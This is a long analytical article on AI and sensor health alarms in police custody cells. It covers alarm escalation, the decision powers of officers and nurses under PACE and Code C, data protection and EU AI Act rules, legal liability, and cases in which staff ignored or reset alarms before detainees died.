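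The Bayes Centre, the University of Edinburgh institute where Viapontica is based, says the project was meant to reduce health risks to detainees and save the hours police officers spend on duties outside their main role. The developers' most original idea was to take an objective baseline when a person arrives, so that staff could judge later changes against it. Both accounts call the work a feasibility study, and neither reports how long a clinician took to answer a warning or what happened next. Police Scotland has also run a competition for remote monitoring without wearables, offering up to £30,000 for each early study and up to £200,000 for a prototype. UKAuthority's *Police Scotland to test remote health monitoring in custody suites* reported that the force wanted remote medical consultations as well as an alert system.

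There is a good case for involving a clinician early. A nurse can interpret a falling oxygen level better than a sergeant can, and is less likely to attribute it to drink. Sending the alarm straight to the nurse also removes a step at the busiest desk in the building. This suits conditions that worsen over hours, such as alcohol withdrawal, where the useful response is an assessment.

Sending the alarm to a clinician in another building works much less well for a person who has stopped breathing, because the clinician cannot open the door and has to ring the suite to ask someone who can. Newcastle University's *Care Detained* (2026), which draws on a study of healthcare in English police custody, reports that low investment has left healthcare professionals increasingly spread across several suites. A custody nurse interviewed by the IOPC named recruitment as the biggest challenge, because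 new staff can take months to start and rotas have gaps in the meantime. An alarm that went only to the nurse would therefore be least reliable on the shifts with the fewest healthcare staff. The custody officer also knows things the sensor does not measure, such as when the detainee was last roused and what they said.

Bypassing the custody officer makes more sense in the other direction, towards the cells. If the alarm goes straight to the detention officer in the corridor, nobody has to wait for the custody officer to pass it on. The custody officer needs to know about the alarm, but the detention officer does not need their approval to go to the cell.

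### Acknowledgement and escalation

When someone presses a button to acknowledge an alarm, the system records that a person has seen it, but not whether anyone has left the desk. If the button also cancels the message to the next person, a single press can end the response before anyone goes to the cell. It would be safer to let the escalation timer run until someone confirms that they are at the cell. Police in Prince Albert, Saskatchewan, already log their cell checks electronically with "tag buttons" (Maxwell, 2026, *Police officer tells Inquest about sweeping changes made after in-custody death*). A force with a tag at every cell door could use it to stop the timer.

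Hospitals have set very different time limits for passing on an unanswered alarm. The system that sent alarms to the assigned nurse passed them to the nursing station after 20 seconds without a response. In *A pilot study to investigate real-time digital alerting from wearable sensors*, which involved surgical patients, a vital sign had to stay abnormal for ten minutes before the nurse received an alert. The nurse received a reminder 15 minutes later, and the senior nurse received the alert only after it had gone unacknowledged for 30 minutes. That delay may be tolerable for a patient who is slowly developing an infection. In a police cell, the senior person would hear of the problem 40 minutes after it began, by which time a detainee on half-hourly checks would have had a visit anyway.

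A force therefore needs more than one timer. If a sensor detects no breathing, the alarm should pass to the next person within 20 or 30 seconds. A low-battery alert can wait several minutes. Whoever comes next on the list must also be in the building, which rules out many duty inspectors.

The people at each end of an alarm also need to be able to talk to each other. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* reports that hospitals which replaced one-way pagers with two-way devices raised the share of messages with a confirmed reply from as low as 19% to as high as 100%. Those are the extremes, so they are a poor guide to what a typical hospital gained. But the reason for the improvement applies equally to custody. If a detention officer can answer "I'm with the woman in cell 4, send someone else", the system doesn't lose time waiting for a reply.

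These arrangements can fail at a shift change if the alarm still goes to someone who has gone home. Nurses on the ward with the 20-second timer handed their work phones to colleagues before tasks they could not interrupt, because the software had no formal way to transfer responsibility. A custody suite could require the incoming officer to log in and test the handset before the outgoing one logs out. The College of Policing already asks custody officers to make sure staff rouse every detainee during handover or as soon as practicable afterwards. Police custody inspectors, writing in the IOPC's collection, want healthcare staff to attend handovers too. The handover should also cover any alarms from the last few hours, including false ones.

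### Four calls in Oklahoma County

A killing in an American jail, which involved no AI alarm, shows that a human relay can fail badly even when the warning is clear. Oklahoma Watch's *Long Story Short* (2026) describes how Messiah Shanks, a detainee on the 12th floor of the Oklahoma County Detention Center, heard groans and punches at about 1.30 one morning in April 2025. He called the jail's emergency line and said that someone was dying. The operator told him that the staff who made the hourly visual checks would be along soon.

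When nobody had come after 12 minutes, Shanks rang again, and then again two minutes later, but nobody answered either call. When the operator answered a fourth call, she said that she had let someone know. Investigators allege that she had told nobody. Prosecutors charged her with manslaughter, and her lawyer has asked the court to decide whether she is fit to stand trial.

A contract worker reached the floor around 2 a.m., followed by an officer who opened the cell. Clinton Pike's cellmate had beaten him, and Pike died in hospital at 3.10. Oklahoma Watch's headline gives the delay as 45 minutes, but the times in the story suggest it was closer to 30. The officer testified that he had been in the booking area on the ground floor and that the lift takes five to ten minutes to reach the 12th floor.

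An escalation timer would have dealt with the two unanswered calls. It would probably have done nothing about the first call, because the operator answered it and most systems treat an answered call as a success. Shanks could not see whether his message had gone any further, and the operator could not go to the cell herself. In an earlier death at the same jail, in 2021, Gregory Davis made 893 calls for help while he was dying of a perforated ulcer, and officers missed checks that could have saved him.

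### The walk and the cell door

Distances are shorter in a police custody suite than in a 13-storey jail, but the layout can still affect how quickly someone reaches a cell. Maxwell reported that the jury at the Prince Albert inquest heard about Saul Laliberte, who suffered repeated violent seizures in a police cell before he died in 2021. The sergeant in charge was on the second floor and was also responsible for officers on the street. The force has since given the cells a dedicated supervisor, moved the sergeant's office down to the cell block and brought in a paramedic from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. It has also installed vital-sign monitoring with alarms in 12 of its 33 cells. The inquest evidence does not separate the effects of these changes, but moving the office helps detainees in all 33 cells and would still help if the monitoring system failed.

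Not everyone who receives an alarm responds in person immediately. In a survey of 56 nurses, *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* found that only 23% went straight to the room of a newborn in intensive care on a critical alarm. Nurses usually looked at their handheld device first and considered what they knew about the baby. They have continuous readings and a medical history to consult, whereas a detention officer may have only a camera picture of a blanket, which gives much less reason to delay going to the cell.

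The officer who reaches the cell needs a key. The College of Policing requires staff to carry a cell key and a ligature cutter when they visit or observe detainees, but someone who runs from the booking-in desk may have neither. Under the guidance, staff should also look through the spyhole or hatch before they open the door, which takes a few seconds and may prevent an assault.

A rule against entering alone can cause a much longer delay. If a force requires two people to open the door of a violent detainee, an officer may have to stand outside watching a man who does not move while the only available colleague is at the other end of the suite. Detainees do attack staff, so the rule has a purpose, but a force could keep it and still reduce the delay by alerting both people at once. The force also needs to decide beforehand whether an officer may go in alone when a detainee does not respond,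 so that the officer does not have to work that out during an emergency.

### Checking the detainee and starting first aid

Inside the cell, the officer calls the detainee's name and shakes them gently. The person should then answer simple questions, such as where they live, and follow commands, such as lifting an arm. If they fail any part of this, Code C requires staff to call a healthcare professional or an ambulance. The College of Policing is stricter, advising staff to call an ambulance whenever they cannot rouse a person, and to ask any healthcare professional at the station to attend in the meantime. This advice is much safer when the nurse is twenty minutes away, because it does not let the officer call only the nurse and wait. To follow it, the officer also needs a radio or a colleague, because one person cannot properly give chest compressions and brief the ambulance service at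 the same time.

Jennifer Wade's death in the Cuyahoga County jail in Cleveland, which also involved no AI alarm, shows how this stage can go wrong with several staff present. According to News 5 Cleveland's *Newly-released video again raises questions about jail's response in emergency*, an officer in the jail's mental health unit noticed just before 4 a.m. on 23 February 2025 that Wade was lying in the same position on her cell floor. The officer called Wade's name and thought she saw movement. About nine minutes later, two officers went to the door, called a nurse and said Wade might be pretending to be unconscious. A county report said she had done so before.

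The nurse arrived three minutes later and went in. Within another minute someone said that Wade was "ice cold", and staff could not find a pulse. News 5 Cleveland reports that more than 15 minutes passed between staff finding her and the first chest compressions, while Hailer puts the delay at nearly 20. Wade, who was 41, died of heart failure. She may have been beyond help long before the officers reached the door. In News 5 Cleveland's *State reopens review of woman's death in county custody* (2026), an officer says on a recording that she had been on the floor "all day", since the day shift, which would mean that the warning was also not passed on when the shift changed.

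A state inspector later found that staff had not started CPR immediately. News 5 Cleveland's *Review finds jail violated state standards in woman's death* (2026) reports a further finding that only three of the 12 officers and supervisors who responded held a CPR certificate. The county disputes this and has submitted training documents that it says show all 12 were certified.

A wristband might have raised the alarm hours earlier, but the officers it brought to the woman's door would still have suspected her of pretending. Under the rousing rule in English and Welsh custody, a detainee counts as roused only after giving a full spoken answer. Staff therefore call an ambulance for a silent detainee without having to decide whether the person can't answer or won't, though the call will occasionally be unnecessary.

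### A time budget

First-aid courses commonly teach that brain injury begins about four to six minutes after the heart stops. Shorter delays are also unsafe, and an emergency-care expert told News 5 Cleveland that even a ten-second gap in CPR can be disastrous. Hailer reports that New Jersey and Nebraska require prison officers to give CPR within four minutes of an emergency, in line with the standards of the American Correctional Association.

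The table compares that limit with two versions of the same alarm in a custody suite. The sensor's 45-second wait comes from General Electric's old radar prototype, and all the other times are assumptions. In the first version, a detention officer is free and may enter alone. In the second, the first recipient does not answer, the alarm goes to the next person after two minutes, and the officer who responds must wait outside the cell for a colleague.

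| Step | Officer free | Everyone busy |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor waits before raising the alarm | 0:45 | 0:45 |
| Someone accepts the alarm | 0:15 | 2:15 |
| Walk to the cell | 0:45 | 1:30 |
| Wait for a second officer | 0:00 | 2:00 |
| Look through the hatch, unlock and enter | 0:20 | 0:20 |
| Try to rouse the detainee | 0:25 | 0:25 |
| Radio for an ambulance and start CPR | 0:15 | 0:15 |
| **Total** | **2:45** | **7:30** |

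The busy suite exceeds the limit by three and a half minutes, although the sensor performed just as well there. An instant sensor would save 45 seconds. Cutting the escalation timer from two minutes to 20 seconds would save 100 seconds, and alerting the second officer early enough to cut the wait outside the door to 30 seconds would save another 90. Those last two changes together would bring the total down to 4 minutes 20 seconds, which is still 20 seconds over the limit.

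The suite with a free officer has more than a minute to spare, so it could double the sensor's waiting time to reduce false alarms and still start CPR after 3:30. The busy suite could not do this without starting CPR too late. A supplier's default setting may therefore suit one shift but not the next.

Half-hourly checks do much worse than either version. If a detainee collapses at a random moment between two punctual visits, the average wait is 15 minutes, and the steps at the door add another minute. CPR would start within four minutes only if the next visit came within three minutes of the collapse, a chance of one in ten. With hourly checks the chance is one in 20. Even the slow alarm would usually bring help sooner than the routine visit, though in about one case in five the visit would come first.

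These sums apply when the heart stops without warning. After an opioid overdose, breathing usually fails first and the heart may keep beating for some minutes, which gives staff a little longer. Other conditions give much more notice. Three days after Ashland County's jail began using its wristbands, one raised an alarm about a man whose heart rate had dropped during alcohol withdrawal, and he went to intensive care. His nurse told WYSU that staff would have caught it anyway, and that the alarm had brought them to him a little sooner than planned.

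## Which decisions belong to software, officers and health staff

When a detention officer reaches a cell after an alarm, someone still has to decide whether to go in, wake the detainee, watch them more closely, move them out of the cell or call an ambulance. In England and Wales, the *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984* (PACE), the main statute on police powers, gives most of these decisions to the custody officer. Code C and the College of Policing's guidance add detail, and the guidance is sometimes stricter. These rules deal mainly with human observers and CCTV, so applying them to an AI alarm takes some interpretation.

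### Who holds each decision

Section 39 of PACE makes the custody officer responsible for ensuring that staff treat everyone detained at the station in line with the Act and its codes, and record what the codes require. If the custody officer hands a detainee over for interview, the interviewing officer takes on this duty until the detainee returns. The interviewer is therefore the first person responsible for responding to a wristband alarm in the interview room, and a force that uses wristbands should make sure interviewers know how to respond.

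The simplest decision is whether to enter the cell. The College of Policing makes custody staff directly responsible for observing detainees, so they have little reason to ask permission first. Any trained officer or member of staff can then rouse the detainee.

In practice, whoever rouses the detainee decides whether to call an ambulance. Annex H of *PACE Code C 2023*, which contains the rousing test, does not require staff to get approval before they call. A detention officer can therefore radio for an ambulance from the cell and tell the custody officer straight afterwards. A drunk man who groans, swears and rolls over, but doesn't say where he lives or lift an arm when asked, has failed the test.

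A detainee who answers questions sensibly may still need medical attention. The College of Policing's *Detention and custody risk assessment* (2013) lists symptoms for which the responsible officer should consider an immediate transfer to hospital and should at least have a healthcare professional examine the person. These include abnormal breathing, unexplained vomiting, and drowsiness that lasts more than an hour when the person would normally be wide awake. So if the alarm was about someone's breathing, the officer should watch the person breathe as well as check for a sensible answer to "What's your name?"

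The custody officer alone sets the observation level and records the reasons. A healthcare professional recommends a level, both in writing and in person. Under the College's guidance, any change in level, up or down, must be based on a current risk assessment that someone has thoroughly reviewed. An alarm is a good reason to carry out that review, but not a substitute for it.

The custody officer also decides whether to move a detainee to another cell, for example one with a camera. Only a custody officer can authorise release, and some forces have used risk scores to inform that decision. A health alarm does not directly affect it, because a detainee who goes to hospital can remain in police detention. Under PACE, time in hospital does not count towards the detention limit, except when officers are questioning the detainee.

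A more senior officer cannot simply overrule the custody officer. If an inspector gives a direction that conflicts with the custody officer's decision about a detainee, section 39 requires the custody officer to refer the matter at once to a superintendent responsible for the station. The section has no such procedure for disagreements with a nurse or software.

Whoever answers the alarm must also write down what they found. The College of Policing rejects entries such as "visit correct" and "checked in order", so "Alarm, cell 9, all in order" isn't enough. After rousing a detainee, staff must record the detainee's actual answers, so that the next officer has something to compare with if the detainee is harder to wake half an hour later.

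### The four observation levels

The College's guidance sets four levels of observation. The table gives the minimum physical checks at each and the part that technology can play.

| Level | Who it is for | Physical checks | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. General | Every detainee, as a minimum | At least hourly; staff may let a sleeping person sleep if the assessment found no foreseeable risk | Does not replace the checks |
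| 2. Intermittent | People affected by drink or drugs, or whose level of consciousness causes concern | A visit and rousing at least every 30 minutes | CCTV and other devices may support the visits |
| 3. Constant | People at heightened risk, for example of self-harm | A visit at least every 30 minutes, with constant observation in between | Staff watch CCTV constantly and may use other devices |
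| 4. Close proximity | People at the highest risk of self-harm | A member of staff near enough to intervene immediately | May add to the supervision but cannot provide it |

Level 4 clearly requires someone to be present, because a camera can't take a ligature off someone's neck. Level 3 is more ambiguous. The guidance permits "other technologies", but it is unclear whether staff may use them alongside a person watching CCTV or in place of one. If sensors could replace that person, a force could fit them in 14 cells and claim that one officer at a desk had 14 people under constant observation. Using them only alongside the person is safer and fits the rest of the guidance better, as staff must record the name of whoever is watching the screen.

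According to the guidance page, which the College of Policing revised in May 2024, cameras and monitoring devices may be effective in alerting staff to self-harm or suicide attempts, but officers should not rely on them to monitor a medical condition. Radar fits this guidance poorly because suppliers promote it mainly for spotting medical emergencies, and it may register the movements of a person harming themselves as healthy activity. A future revision could treat cameras and vital-sign sensors separately, but for now a force that uses a breathing sensor in place of medical observation is departing from national guidance.

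The College never accepts a look through the spyhole as a welfare check, and staff should move a blanket that hides a sleeping person's face. The custody officer who answers the alarm in cell 9 by looking at a blanket on a screen has therefore not checked the man.

### A one-way rule

A force could build these limits into a rule that the software may prompt more care but never less. An alarm could lead to an extra visit, an early rousing or a call to the nurse. A normal reading, or a whole night without an alarm, would never be a reason to cancel a visit, lengthen the gap between visits or lower the observation level.

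Several existing provisions already follow this rule, although neither PACE nor the guidance states it in these words. The College permits technology only to enhance the monitoring of a detainee's welfare. Staff must follow a healthcare professional's advice on how often to rouse someone, unless the custody officer wants it done more often. Under Code C, staff who have any doubt about an ailment must call the healthcare professional. If staff doubt whether a "do not resuscitate" order is valid, they should start CPR. A custody officer who switches off a cell buzzer because a detainee keeps misusing it must put another safeguard in place, such as moving the detainee to a cell where someone can watch them continuously.

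The main reason for the rule is that an unnecessary visit takes a few minutes, while a visit that the software wrongly cancels may have been the last chance to find a person alive. A visit also reveals far more than a sensor does. The detention officer may hear slurred speech, smell vomit or notice that a talkative man has gone quiet, while the radar readings stay normal.

One reasonable objection is that a strict one-way rule ignores useful information, because an emergency is less likely when a good sensor has not raised an alarm. In the hypothetical force with 10,000 detentions, five emergencies, a 90% detection rate and 500 false alarms, the chance of an emergency is one in 2,000 before anyone looks at the sensor. Among the roughly 9,500 detentions without an alarm, the chance falls to about one in 19,000, because the sensor misses only half an emergency on average. A critic could therefore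 ask why staff should keep waking somebody every half hour when the risk has fallen by nearly nine-tenths.

The 90% detection rate is invented, and tests on volunteers holding their breath in front of a radar provide little evidence of the rate for drunk people under blankets. The calculation also counts only the kinds of emergency that the sensor was designed to find. A force that measured a high detection rate in its own cells would have a stronger argument for fewer visits, and the one-way rule would not stop it from making that argument, because the rule restricts the software. A healthcare professional could still look at a night of steady readings, examine the detainee and advise less frequent rousing, because Code C makes the half-hourly interval subject to clinical directions.

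The rule should define "more care" as more attention from a person, such as a visit, a conversation or a medical examination. Taking away someone's clothes would not count, though some custody officers might see it as the cautious response to a self-harm alarm. The College warns that seizing and replacing clothing may not remove the risk, and may distress the detainee and so make self-harm more likely. It suggests level 3 or 4 observation as a possible alternative.

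### What the rule costs in staff time

The time false alarms take depends on how staff respond to them. If 500 false alarms a year each lead to one three-minute visit, the hypothetical force spends only 25 hours a year on them. The total grows if each alarm also raises the observation level. Suppose each alarm comes halfway through an average detention of about 14 hours, and staff then visit the person every half hour instead of every hour. That adds seven visits, or 21 minutes, per alarm, which comes to 175 hours a year. Constant observation, with one member of staff watching one detainee for the remaining seven hours, would take 3,500 hours a year, roughly the work of two full-time employees.

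The software should trigger a visit and a review, and the custody officer should decide the observation level. If an alarm could raise the level automatically and nobody felt able to lower it, the suite would fill with people on level 3, and staff would have less time for those who needed it. The College of Policing tells custody officers to reduce monitoring when they are satisfied that the risk has fallen. After a false alarm, the officer could record what the visit found and return the person to the earlier level as soon as the review supports it.

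The rule also limits how much staff time a force can save by buying sensors. Fourteen drunk detainees who must be roused every half hour need 28 visits an hour. At three minutes each, that is 84 minutes of work every hour, more than one person can do. Under current guidance, sensors can't replace any of those visits, so the business case for them has to rest on emergencies found between visits.

Repeated waking also leaves detainees tired before a police interview, and constant watching is intrusive. These are good reasons to reduce false alarms, but they only weakly support letting the software cancel checks.

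### When a healthcare professional disagrees with the system

If the nurse is worried but the sensor has not raised an alarm, the one-way rule clearly requires staff to follow the nurse's judgement. It is harder to decide what to do when the sensor raises an alarm about someone the nurse thinks is well.

Suppose the nurse examined the man in cell 9 at 2.30, thought he was just drunk and drove to her other suite. She may have been right even though the alarm sounded at 3.10, because he may have stopped breathing since she left. The College's guidance says a detainee may need medical attention again if their condition worsens after an assessment. The officer should therefore go to the cell and rouse him. If he fails the Annex H test, the earlier examination is no reason to delay the ambulance. The same applies if the nurse says over the telephone that it's probably a false alarm, because she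 can't see him.

Once the nurse is in the cell and the man is awake, she can count his breaths and check his oxygen. If she finds nothing wrong, she should be able to end the response to that alarm, including any automatic ambulance call, because her checks are better evidence than the system's poor measurement. The next alarm still needs another visit, and the half-hourly rousing continues unless she gives a clinical direction to change it.

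A custody officer who still disagrees can ask for more care than the nurse advised. If the nurse's instructions are unclear, Code C requires the officer to ask her what she means, especially about how often staff should visit. The guidance on hospitals offers a model for more serious disagreements. Officers who think a hospital is discharging a detainee too early should consider asking for a second opinion or having a healthcare professional speak to the consultant. The officer could include the system's readings when raising the concern. But the absence of an alarm would not be enough reason for the custody officer to give the detainee less care than the nurse advised.

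### Automated decisions in data protection law

A system that measures a detainee's breathing processes personal data, so data protection law also limits what it can decide. Part 3 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* covers police processing for law enforcement purposes. Parliament rewrote Part 3's rules on automated decisions in 2025, and the new sections 50A to 50D came fully into force on 5 February 2026. *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025), guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), confirms that all the data protection changes now apply.

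Under the new rules, a decision is "based solely on automated processing" if no person has meaningful involvement in it, and "significant" if it has an adverse legal effect, or a similarly significant adverse effect, on the person it concerns. If a significant decision uses sensitive data, such as health data, the police can leave it to software only with the person's explicit consent or where the law requires or authorises the decision. If it uses only other personal data, they can automate it but must tell the person, let them make representations and contest the decision, and provide human intervention.

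The word "adverse" fits the one-way rule quite well. Software that sends an officer to a cell, or even calls an ambulance by itself, would not normally be making an adverse decision. Software that cut a drunk man's visits from every half hour to every hour might well be making one, because he would lose a protection against dying in his cell. Because the decision would rest on health data, the force would need his explicit consent or legal authority. A man too drunk to say where he lives can't give meaningful consent, and Code C requires the half-hourly visits unless a healthcare professional directs otherwise. The right to contest the decision would also be of little use to him while he was unconscious.

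Part 3 may not cover this monitoring. A force could argue that checking someone's breathing serves a welfare purpose rather than a law enforcement one. If that is right, the general UK data protection rules would apply. They contain similar restrictions, but a decision can count as significant under them without being adverse, so even an automatic ambulance call would need more careful legal work.

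A person's involvement must also be meaningful. An officer who clicks "accept" on every recommendation to reduce visits would be a doubtful safeguard. The Act gives no precise test, but anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far profiling led to the decision. Ministers can define meaningful involvement further in regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. Computer Weekly's *UK data reforms become law* reported civil society groups' criticism that the changes weaken the right not to be subject to automated decisions and give ministers extensive powers. The earlier law banned all significant decisions made solely by software unless the law required or authorised them. The new law keeps such a ban only for sensitive data, which matters more for risk scores than for breathing sensors.

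Police in EU countries work under national laws that implement the 2016 Law Enforcement Directive, which the British rules also came from. Article 11 of the directive prohibits solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless the law authorises such decisions and provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention.

### Whether the EU AI Act covers a cell alarm

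Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. The Act binds a supplier that sells the same sensor in Ireland or France, though not a police force in England.

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and it is unclear whether a cell alarm is one. Some alarms may not be AI under the Act. Its recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules set entirely by people, and General Electric's old radar prototype followed rules that engineers had written by hand. Software that has learned from recordings to recognise breathing is much more likely to count as AI.

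The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) describe two routes to high-risk status. The first, through product safety law, covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs a third-party assessment before sale. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 included medical devices among these products. A radar sold in the EU as a medical device for measuring heart and breathing rates could therefore be high-risk wherever the buyer puts it, including a police cell.

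The second route is a list of uses in Annex III of the Act. The nearest entry, as reprinted by SpringLex (2024), covers systems that classify emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or set priorities for them, and systems for emergency patient triage. An alarm that only sends a detention officer to cell 9 probably falls outside this entry, because the officer is already responsible for the detainee and isn't an emergency service in the ordinary sense. If the system called an ambulance itself, it would be much closer to dispatching one. A system that ranked several sick detainees for a nurse might count as triage.

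The law enforcement part of the list is a poor match for breathing alarms. It includes assessing the risk that someone will become the victim of a crime, and the European Commission gives domestic violence risk assessment as a typical example. Software that predicted an attack by a cellmate might fit, but software that detected that a sleeping man's breathing was failing would not, because an overdose or a seizure isn't a crime against him. This part also covers some assessments of reoffending risk, so the Act applies much more clearly to risk scores than to breathing alarms.

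Human involvement does not exempt a supplier from these rules. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the draft guidelines, it has no effect on whether a system is high-risk because it doesn't change the system's intended purpose. The Act has an exception for listed systems that do not materially influence decisions, but another law firm, Gowling WLG, describes it as narrow and subject to documentation. A supplier would struggle to use it for an alarm whose whole purpose is to make someone go to a cell immediately.

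None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. This amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The duties for uses on the Annex III list were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A force that buys a sensor now should therefore ask for Article 14's features in the contract, however the system is eventually classified.

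### The duty to protect life

Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life and binds British police through the Human Rights Act 1998. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that a state breaches Article 2 if its authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life and failed to take reasonable measures against it. The court applied this test in *Edwards v United Kingdom* (2002), after a prisoner killed his cellmate. Agencies that knew the killer was dangerous had not told the prison. The College of Policing's guidance on managing custody draws on *Edwards* to stress the need to share information about vulnerable detainees.

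A logged alarm could be powerful evidence in such a case because it records the person, the time and the danger. Because the test includes what the authorities ought to have known, a force could not easily defend itself by showing that nobody had looked at the screen.

The force might instead argue that its alarms were nearly always false, so one more did not indicate a real risk. In *Rabone v Pennine Care NHS Trust* (2012), which concerned a psychiatric patient who killed herself while on leave from hospital, the UK Supreme Court accepted that the risk was real on evidence that put it at about 5% on the first day and higher on the following days. In the hypothetical force, the share of alarms that are real is 0.9% if it monitors everyone, well below that 5%, and 6.7% if it monitors only those at most risk, slightly above it. Courts do not apply a percentage threshold, and a judge might give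 this comparison little weight when the reasonable measure was a three-minute walk. But it shows that frequent false alarms could weaken the legal significance of each alarm as well as the staff's response.

A force with no sensors would know less and so avoid one kind of damaging evidence, but it would still have to visit intoxicated detainees every half hour and notice what a careful officer would notice. Article 2 requires reasonable measures, so a court is unlikely to treat the lack of radar as a breach while evidence for its use in custody remains limited.

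### What an alarm log shows in American law

American courts often ask more narrowly what the individual officer actually knew. In *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994), a case about violence against a prisoner, the US Supreme Court held that an official violates the Eighth Amendment only if they know of a substantial risk of serious harm and disregard it. The official must have been aware of facts that pointed to the risk and have concluded that the risk existed. A jury can infer this knowledge from the circumstances, including how obvious the risk was.

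*Farmer* did not involve an automated alarm, so applying it to an alarm log is an inference. A log showing that an officer acknowledged "no breathing detected" would be strong evidence that the officer had the relevant facts, but it would not prove that the officer believed them. An officer who had answered 200 false alarms that month could say, perhaps honestly, that they thought this was another. A poor alarm system could therefore give its users a defence under *Farmer*. But the court also said that officials cannot escape liability by refusing to verify facts that they strongly suspect to be true, so an officer who thought the alarm might be real and muted it to avoid finding out would be at serious risk of liability.

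An alarm that nobody opened is weaker evidence against any individual under this test. It may be stronger evidence against the county or city, especially if the log shows hundreds of unopened alarms that managers never followed up on.

*Farmer* concerned a convicted prisoner, but most people in police cells are awaiting charge or trial. Some federal appeals courts now apply a more objective test to these detainees. In *Castro v. County of Los Angeles* (2016), officers put a drunk man in a sobering cell at a sheriff's station. He pounded on the window in the door, nobody came, and another detainee beat him severely. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, asked whether a reasonable officer in the circumstances would have appreciated the high risk. Under that test, whether an officer sincerely believed the alarm was false matters less than whether that belief was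 reasonable. Other appeals courts still require proof of what the officer actually knew, so the same log could lead to different results in different states.

Under cases including *City of Canton v. Harris* (1989), a city is liable only for its own policies, customs and failures to train. Geraldine Harris slumped to the floor several times at an Ohio police station, and nobody called for medical help. The city let shift commanders decide whether a detainee needed medical care, and there was evidence that they had no special training for this beyond first aid. The Supreme Court held that inadequate training can make a city liable if it reflects deliberate indifference to people's rights. A city that installed a breathing alarm without training anyone to respond would risk a similar claim.

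### Who answers for a failure

In England and Wales, the officer or detention officer is usually the easiest person to identify, because the custody record names whoever made or missed the check. They may face misconduct proceedings and, in the worst cases, prosecution for gross negligence manslaughter. Under PACE, a breach of Code C does not by itself make an officer liable to criminal or civil proceedings, but a court can take it into account. Regulations that have applied since April 2015 also bring contractors' staff within the IOPC's remit.

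The force has broader liability, because a chief constable is liable for wrongs that officers commit in the course of their duties, and the courts have long held that police owe detainees a duty of care. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1999), the House of Lords held the police liable after a man they knew was a suicide risk hanged himself from a cell door hatch that officers had left open. It halved the damages because he was partly responsible for his own death.

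A force also has duties as an organisation. The College of Policing stresses that an employer's duties under health and safety law, which include providing safe equipment and a safe system of work, are personal and cannot be delegated. A contract with a sensor supplier or healthcare company can divide up the work and settle who pays if something goes wrong, but the force keeps its duty. A force can also commit corporate manslaughter if a gross failure in how it organises its activities causes a death and senior management played a substantial part in that failure. An investigator would examine an arrangement such as 14 sensors that share one handset, with nobody assigned to carry it.

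The death of Thomas Orchard shows how responsibility can shift from staff to the force. He collapsed in a police cell in Exeter in 2012 after staff restrained him and put a webbing belt around his face, and he died a week later. A jury acquitted a custody sergeant and two detention officers of manslaughter. The chief constable's office of Devon and Cornwall Police later admitted a health and safety offence over the belt, and a judge fined it £234,500. The offence was exposing people to risk, so the prosecution did not have to prove that the belt killed him. By the same reasoning, a force might be held responsible for introducing an alarm system without a safe procedure, even if nobody could show that a quicker response would have saved the detainee.

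The supplier is the hardest to hold responsible. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the producer of a defective product is liable for death or injury caused by the defect, even if the producer was not careless. The family would have to show that the sensor was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a court would take the supplier's warnings into account. A warning that the product does not replace physical checks therefore helps the supplier and shifts attention back to the force. It is also uncertain how far the Act covers software supplied without hardware. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software, but it covers only products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and does not apply in Britain.

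Changes to an alarm's settings can make it harder to decide who is responsible for a missed emergency. If the sensor was set to the threshold its maker recommended, the family can clearly blame the maker. But if a sergeant had doubled the waiting time because the alarm kept waking people, the supplier will blame that change, and the force will ask why the product allowed it without a warning. A force should therefore keep a dated record of every change to the thresholds and waiting times, with the name of the person who approved it.

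## Ignored alarms: why staff mute, reset or delay

When an alarm sounds, staff can mute it or reset it, which clears it so that the system starts afresh. They can do either without going to the cell. Police forces have published little about how often this happens. The best evidence comes from Essex, where two teenagers died after staff left them alone on mental health wards equipped with Oxevision, the camera system that Devon and Cornwall Police also put in cells.

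### Morgan-Rose Hart

Morgan-Rose Hart, 18, was on hourly checks at the Derwent Centre in Harlow. On the afternoon of 6 July 2022 she told staff she was going to shower. The Oxevision camera has no view of the bathroom, so the system raised an alarm when anyone spent more than three minutes there. INQUEST (2023), a charity that supports bereaved families, puts the alarm at about 3.30 p.m. The trust's policy required a physical check, but somebody reset the alarm and nobody went to look. Staff eventually found her unresponsive on the bathroom floor with a ligature around her neck, and she died six days later.

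Accounts of the inquest differ on what happened to the alarm. BBC News' *Essex mental health patient died despite staff alarm* reported that it was active for more than 52 minutes. Doughty Street Chambers' *Morgan-Rose Hart*, published by the chambers of her mother's barrister, says that she was found more than 50 minutes after someone disabled it. The coroner's report, Hayes (2023), *Morgan-Rose Hart*, settles most of this. It times the alarm at 3.31 p.m. and records that someone reset it on "display 01". Staff found her at 4.20 p.m., almost 50 minutes later. The reset stopped the red alarm and its sound, but the tile for her room stayed amber as a silent warning that she was in the bathroom. The BBC's longer figure probably includes the three minutes she spent in the bathroom before the alarm.

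Nobody went to the room in response to the amber tile. Staff tried several times to take her pulse and breathing rate through the system, but it couldn't give a reading because she was in the bathroom. Nobody had physically checked on her since 2.06 p.m., and later entries in her observation record were false. The jury found that neglect contributed to her death. According to Doughty Street Chambers, it also found that most of the ward's staff had no training in Oxevision.

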